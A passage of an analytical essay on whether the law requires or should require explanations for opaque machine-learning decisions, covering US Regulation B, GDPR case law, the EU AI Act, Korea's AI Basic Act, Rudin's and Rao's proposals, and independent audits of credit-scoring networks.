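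In other respects the standard is lenient. A lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The woman's letter could therefore cite her area of residence without further explanation. This would satisfy the duty to give reasons, although the use of postcodes might still break discrimination law. The duty is partly meant to expose such practices.

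Lenders can also choose among several methods of selecting the reasons. The interpretation describes two for scoring systems. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants. The two methods can give different results. Suppose an applicant gets 2 points for employment and 1 for savings. People who only just passed averaged 2.5 for employment and 3 for savings, so under the first method her biggest shortfall is in savings. All applicants averaged 5 and 3.5, so under the second it is in employment. The lender may use either method, so the law accepts more than one correct answer. In practice, a letter would probably mention both factors, since lenders can give several reasons.

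These calculations need separate points for each factor, which a neural network doesn't have. But the interpretation allows any method that gives "substantially similar" results, and SHAP has a reasonable claim to be one. In an additive model, where gᵢ gives the points for factor i, the standard version of SHAP assigns that factor the value

$$\phi_i=g_i(x_i)-\bar g_i$$

where ḡᵢ is the average number of points for that factor among all applicants. This is exactly the comparison with all applicants that the interpretation describes. SHAP extends the calculation to models without separate points. Regulation B doesn't settle whether the results are still "substantially similar" in that case, because there are no points to compare them with.

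The limits of SHAP proved by Bilodeau and colleagues matter to an applicant who wants to know which way to change a factor, but they matter less to whether a lender can comply with the law, because the lender doesn't have to tell her how a factor counted.

A lender can also find reasons without SHAP:

1. It gives the network the details of someone it approved.
2. It replaces those details with the refused woman's, one fact at a time. If the network still approves, the replacement stays. If the network refuses, the lender undoes the replacement.
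3. When it has tried all 20 facts, those that still belong to the approved applicant are the reasons. Changing them all would have led to approval.

This takes about 20 runs and no knowledge of how the network works. The letter can't list a fact that the network doesn't use, because replacing that fact never changes the answer. The reasons depend on which approved applicant the lender starts with and on the order of the facts, so a lender could pick the combination that gives the least embarrassing letter. But the method shows that a lender can give reasons that are true of the model even when the model is opaque.

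The method works because each of the 20 facts means something to the applicant. If the network instead read 5,000 payments from her bank account, the same procedure might produce a list of 300 small purchases that each mattered a little. The list would be accurate, but it would hardly be a statement of specific principal reasons, and the official interpretation says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. If the lender can't summarise the list without guessing why the payments affected the network's output, Regulation B rules the network out, at least for refusals.

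A lender can't easily avoid this by adding a person. If the network puts an application into a middle band and an employee then refuses it, the official interpretation requires reasons from both stages, so the lender still has to explain the network's score. The lender could safely let the network approve people and have an employee assess everyone else from the beginning without seeing the scores.

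### Europe's right to the logic of a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Recital 71, part of the regulation's introduction, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank can still make such decisions if they're necessary for a contract, if the law allows them or if the customer explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the customer contest the decision and have a person intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the customer to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

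Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that it doesn't cover individual decisions. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in recital 71 of the regulation, and recitals aren't binding. Selbst and Powles replied the same year that information about the logic is meaningful only if it helps people understand and contest decisions, so Article 15 itself creates the right.

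The Court largely settled the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet disclosed little more than that certain social and demographic data had received equal weight. Biltgen adds that it had told her she had a particularly high credit rating, which seems inconsistent with the refusal.

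The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that she is entitled to an explanation that lets her understand and challenge the decision. The decisive requirement, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, is that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly. General principles aren't enough, and neither is a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation.

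The Austrian court's expert had thought the woman should receive the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that led to the same value. He also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company was telling the truth. The Court suggested instead that it could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

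That suggestion helps users of opaque networks, because they can get this information by running the model again. The bank could tell the woman that a higher income wouldn't have changed the decision but a different postcode would have. It couldn't send her the income rule, because the network didn't actually apply that procedure. The Court's formula therefore excludes a false explanation with high fidelity, but it doesn't clearly require one that is faithful to the network's internal steps. A strict judge might read "procedure and principles" to mean those steps. But the Court didn't think that people need every step, and a full account of a large network's calculations wouldn't be intelligible, as the Court requires.

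The woman can't check any of this herself without access to the network. If the bank claims its model is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. An authority that obtained the model could repeat the bank's runs and compare the results, but it would learn very little from inspecting the weights.

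These duties can also apply to the company that produces the score. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, a German credit agency argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court disagreed. As Biltgen explains, calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If it weren't, the agency would owe the loan applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

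A newer directive on consumer credit, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, covers more cases. Customers will be able to ask for a clear explanation of their credit assessment whenever it involves automated processing of their personal data, even if an employee makes the decision. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing. The wording does not rule out a network whose results the bank can explain after the fact.

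### Interpreting outputs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 contains all three kinds of duty. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The Act calls the developers of these systems providers and the banks that use them deployers. Providers must document a system's general logic, its design and its tests.

Article 13 comes closest to regulating the model itself. It requires providers to design high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Which models this excludes depends on what "interpret" means. An opaque network can comply if a loan officer only has to know that a score of 0.41 means a 41 percent chance of repayment and how often such scores are wrong. If she has to know why this applicant scored 0.41, the provider must supply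 some kind of explanation, but the Act doesn't require it to come from an inherently interpretable model.

Other provisions support the lenient reading. The provider's instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", which suggests that some systems may lack that ability. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their "relevant capacities and limitations", which they can learn partly from test results. These people must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools and methods. The reference to tools suggests lawmakers expected some models to need post-hoc explanation.

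Commentators have disagreed about this since the Act was a draft. Some expected it to force developers to replace opaque models with transparent ones, while others thought post-hoc methods would be enough. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* that the draft relied on documentation and human oversight, and neither required explainability methods nor banned opaque systems. The final wording of Articles 13 and 14 fits that conclusion.

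The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which could make "interpret" a stricter requirement. Delays to those standards were one reason the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

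Article 86 lets the refused customer ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The bank might reply that an employee relied mainly on the network's score and that her postcode was the main reason for that score. It wouldn't have to explain how the network turned the postcode into a score. Citing the income rule would again be risky, because it gets a main element of the decision wrong.

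Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. The GDPR covers refusals made by the network alone, so Article 86 would matter mostly when an employee makes the decision and doesn't rely on the score heavily enough for the GDPR to apply. For consumer loans, the new credit directive may make Article 86 largely redundant even then.

### South Korea and technical feasibility

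South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lists loan screening as an example of "high-impact" AI. Companies that provide such AI must prepare and carry out a plan to explain its results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, its training data. But they have to do this only as far as technically feasible. The Act also states as a basic principle that affected people should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation, subject to a similar limit.

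The qualification could defeat the purpose of the duty. A bank that uses a short table of points must explain its main criteria because it can easily do so, while a bank with an opaque network can argue that a full explanation isn't feasible and that it therefore owes less. On this reading, the duty weakens as the model gets harder to understand, and it can never rule a model out.

On a stricter reading, feasibility could depend on what the best available methods can achieve, not on what the bank has tried. The bank could then hardly claim that 200 runs of its own network were infeasible, and it would have to tell the woman about her postcode. A regulator might go further and ask whether an explainable model could have done the same job. The qualification would then be a reason to avoid opaque models, but this reading seems too broad because nothing in the text concerns choosing a different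 model.

It's also uncertain whether the Act would bind the bank. Its duties apply to businesses that develop AI or use it in the products and services they offer. If the bank buys the network and uses it only to assess its own customers, it may count only as a user. An older Korean law on credit information covers this case better. It lets people ask for the result of an automated credit assessment and the main criteria behind it.

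## Should law forbid models that cannot be explained?

Existing laws leave most opaque models legal, but two proposals would go further. A British parliamentary committee would keep some models, however accurate, out of use until they can produce explanations for their decisions. Rudin would ban an opaque model only where an interpretable one performs as well.

### Two proposed bans

The broader proposal came from the House of Lords committee behind *AI in the UK* (2018), which thought it unacceptable to deploy any AI system that could have a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee accepted that deep neural networks couldn't yet do this, so developers might have to delay them "for particular uses". In some safety-critical settings, it also wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent kinds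 of AI, even if that made the systems less powerful and accurate. The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018) quotes and answers the recommendations.

Read literally, this rule covers almost every general-purpose language model, because someone could use one to assess loan applications. Banning the model itself would also stop people from asking it for recipes. The words "for particular uses" suggest a narrower rule, which would ban using the model to assess loan applications but still allow other uses.

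How much the rule excludes also depends on what counts as "full and satisfactory". The UK Government replied that overemphasising transparency could deter AI development, and that transparency was sometimes too difficult to achieve with deep learning. The health department worried about losing diagnostic tools. It preferred counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the result, and explanations of how the algorithm weights its inputs. A bank can produce a counterfactual by rerunning its network with a different postcode. The committee's rule would exclude very little if that counted as a full explanation, but it would keep every large neural network out of these decisions if the explanation had to cover the network's internal steps.

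Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when there is an interpretable model "with the same level of performance". Selling an opaque model in that case could count as false advertising. She expects companies to resist, since they can't easily charge for each prediction of a model that anyone can copy, so she suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing their models. She warns that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from doing useful work.

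Her rule would barely affect the largest language models. Steerling-8B, the most ambitious interpretable language model described so far, is well behind the frontier, so the developer of a frontier model could truthfully say that no interpretable model performs as well. The rule would have more effect on models that predict rearrest and perhaps on those used for credit scoring.

### One percentage point

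Suppose a bank's opaque network is right about 91 percent of applicants and a readable table of points is right about 90 percent. Under Rudin's rule, the bank must use the table if

$$A_{\text{opaque}}-A_{\text{readable}}\le m$$

where each A is a model's accuracy and m is the largest difference that still counts as the same performance. If m is zero, the network is legal. If m is one percentage point, it's illegal. The choice of margin decides the case, and it would decide many others. In a project that Rudin worked on, which predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1 percent.

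Lawmakers could set the margin according to how much people benefit from being able to read the model. In 100,000 decisions, the network makes 9,000 mistakes and the table makes 10,000. If being able to read the table lets applicants get an extra 1,000 mistakes corrected, both systems end up with the same number of errors, so a margin of one point would not reduce accuracy. If applicants rarely contest decisions, the same margin means about 1,000 more wrong decisions.

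A test may not show which model is better. If the bank tried the two models on 1,000 past applications, both might be right in 880 cases, only the network in 30, only the table in 20, and neither in 70. The network would lead by one point, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.4 to 2.4 points. The bank would fail if it had to prove that its network was better, but it would keep the network if a regulator had to prove that the table was as good. Rudin puts the burden of proof on the companies. With the same pattern of results, they would need about 2,000 applications to show a clear lead.

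The law would also have to specify which mistakes count. If one patient in ten has a disease, the rule "nobody has it" is readable and 90 percent accurate, but it misses every patient who is ill. Accuracy can also differ between testing and use. The COMPAS score needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1 percent of them, more than half of all forms contain an error (73 percent for 130 facts, compared with 3 percent for a model that needs three). Typing errors therefore favour models with few inputs, which are often the readable ones.

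Rudin offers a weaker rule that needs no margin. Anyone who introduces an opaque model would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. Buyers could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth it. A company might put little effort into the interpretable model, but a competitor or an academic could embarrass it by building a better one.

### Rao's trilemma

Rao argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error in those explanations. His argument has four steps:

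1. People can understand explanations only up to some length, say k bits.
2. If the law doesn't restrict capabilities, developers can build a model whose shortest complete description is longer than k bits.
3. Any explanation that people can understand must then differ from the model on at least one input.
4. For a sufficiently complex model, the error is therefore not negligible.

The first three steps follow from Rao's definitions, but the fourth doesn't follow from the third. One mismatch can make the worst-case error large while the average error stays tiny, even if the model is very complex. He doesn't show that the average error must be large for trained networks.

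A regulator can therefore avoid the trilemma by allowing a few exceptions. The lender whose income rule had 100 arbitrary exceptions among ten million customers could easily meet a law that required 99.9 percent agreement, because the short rule alone reaches 99.999 percent.

Rao himself recommends rules of this kind, with a tolerance and a purpose. For a purpose p, the requirement is

$$\kappa_{f,S_p,\mathcal{C}_p}(\delta_p)\le k_p$$

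The left side is the length of the shortest explanation of model f that belongs to an accepted type, 𝒞ₚ, and keeps the error within δₚ on the relevant inputs, Sₚ. The right side is the length of the longest explanation that suits the purpose. For a refused applicant, the relevant inputs might be applications similar to hers, and the explanation should fit in a letter. An auditor searching for hidden exceptions needs to cover all applicants and can read a much longer explanation.

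Nobody can calculate the left side in general, because it is a form of Kolmogorov complexity. But a regulator can ask the company for an explanation, compare its predictions with the model's outputs on the relevant cases, and count the disagreements, all without calculating the left side. She should also change some inputs and run the model again. Otherwise, the rule that wrongly attributed postcode-based refusals to income would pass at a tolerance of 5 percent, since it matched 97 percent of decisions.

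Rao regards a uniform standard as a contradiction if some models can't meet it. He suspects that Article 13 of the EU AI Act has this problem, because it requires both accuracy and outputs that people can interpret. But Article 13 doesn't require a short explanation that reproduces the whole model. A company whose model can't meet a standard can also comply by using another model, which is the purpose of the standard for those who want to exclude opaque models.

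### Does a duty to explain make machine learning pointless?

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, whoever or whatever makes it. We expect people to be able to explain only some of their decisions, such as refusing a loan. Requiring all AI to be explainable would rule out many harmless uses.

His more surprising objection is that a duty to explain removes the reason for using machine learning. An explanation helps someone accept or overrule a decision only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable. If she does, programmers can write those considerations into an ordinary program, and nobody needs a model that learns its own.

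Robbins concludes that machine learning should never make a decision that requires an explanation, so the argument doesn't defend opaque models in high-stakes decisions. For loan refusals, Robbins's conclusion is stricter than Rudin's rule, which would allow a readable model trained on data.

The objection leaves out how much remains to be learned once the acceptable considerations are known. A bank may know that income, debts and missed payments are legitimate considerations and still not know how many missed payments outweigh a high income. A model can learn that from past loans, and if people can read the model, they can check that it uses only those considerations.

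People can also recognise a bad reason that they would never have thought to list. Rudin describes a medical network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. People can see what's wrong with that without a complete theory of diagnosis. Robbins's objection is stronger when the explanation is unfamiliar, for example if a network relies on a texture that no radiologist has studied. A radiologist then can't use the explanation to decide whether to trust the diagnosis, although it might give her something to investigate.

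### The argument from medicine

Doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses several philosophers who think the same should be allowed for AI. Alex John London argued in 2019 that preferring explainable systems to more accurate ones can harm patients whose diseases go undiagnosed. If an opaque network finds ten more cancers per thousand patients than an explainable model does, a ban on the network would leave those ten people without a diagnosis.

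Durán and Jongsma argued in 2021 that doctors may trust an opaque system if it is reliable. Reliability in their sense requires more than high test scores. A program that claimed to detect criminality from faces would not count as reliable, even if it scored well, because experts have no reason to think that faces reveal criminality.

The network that responded to the word "portable" shows one weakness in the argument. Such a network might do well at the hospital that supplied its training images and badly at another with different machines. An explanation could expose this problem, but so could a trial at several hospitals.

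Buijsman replies differently, arguing that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions when a person has the final say. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time without help, and 53.9 percent with advice from a system that was right 86 percent of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates. Those given a system that was 85 percent accurate did worse than those given one that was 75 percent accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

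These experiments show that regulators should test the doctor and the software together, but not that explanations would have helped. Buijsman admits that current explanations usually fail to tell people when to rely on a system. The participants who judged hotel reviews would have done far better by always following the advice, which could just as well be a reason to remove the person.

Buijsman proposes requiring that people can explain the final decision, even if they can't explain the AI that supported it. He would avoid systems that effectively decide while a person merely checks the output. An opaque network could still pick out scans for a second look, for example, if a doctor then made the diagnosis from findings she could name. This seems a better rule than a ban on opaque medical software, but a patient whose scan the network didn't pick out gets no second look, and the doctor can't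 explain why.

*The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) treats explicability as a *prima facie* duty, one that holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it. On this view, a hospital could use an opaque network if it could show that the network saved lives, but not just because the network was cheaper.

### Who writes the explanation?

A company that writes its own explanations decides what to mention and what to leave out. If the bank's letters give income as the reason for a refusal when its network actually used postcodes, the applicant has no way to find out. The bank can also cite its letters as evidence that nobody needs to see the network. A weak duty to explain could therefore make the model's workings less visible, by giving the company a respectable reason to keep them secret.

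Banning opaque models wouldn't end secrecy, because a company can also keep a readable model secret, as the owner of COMPAS does with its score. The remedy is to let someone outside the company run the model and compare the results with the company's claims.

Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, argues that the EU AI Act takes an approach called *qualified transparency*, which gives oversight bodies broad access to information about AI systems while letting companies keep their secrets from competitors and the public. She thinks this may reduce the problem of opacity, but expects several difficulties in achieving the Act's aims.

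### What an audit can and can't show

Independent audits are the main alternative to requiring explanations. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, includes outside assessments but no duty to explain. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* also recommends judging automated systems' decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract.

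An audit can reveal patterns that no explanation of a single decision shows. Suppose an auditor runs the bank's network on 20,000 past applications and finds that it refuses 30 percent of applicants from one ethnic group and 20 percent from another with similar incomes and debts. Each refused applicant could have received an accurate letter about her own case without learning of this difference. The philosopher Maya Krishnan, whose work Buijsman discusses, argues for this reason that people can detect discrimination without explaining the model.

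But the audit doesn't help an applicant contest her own refusal. If it shows that the network is right about 91 percent of applicants, she still doesn't know whether she is one of the other 9 percent. To find out, she needs to know what information the network used and whether the bank had the facts right.

Engineers who can explain a model's mechanism can also predict failures that nobody has tested for. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down on the motorway. A tester would have found this only by trying the software under a full moon. Engineers could have predicted the mistake if they had known that the software treated any yellowish disc above the road as a signal. But researchers can rarely explain large networks this completely, so a law that required such explanations before release would keep frontier models off the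 market. A law that required audits instead would let developers release them with some failures still undiscovered.

When models make decisions about individuals, regulators can require explanations and test whether they are accurate. An auditor with access to a bank's network can sample 1,000 refusal letters at random, change the facts that each letter cites, and see whether the network's decision changes. If the letters cite income but the decisions depend on postcodes, she will discover that the explanations are wrong, and she doesn't need to understand how the network works to do so.
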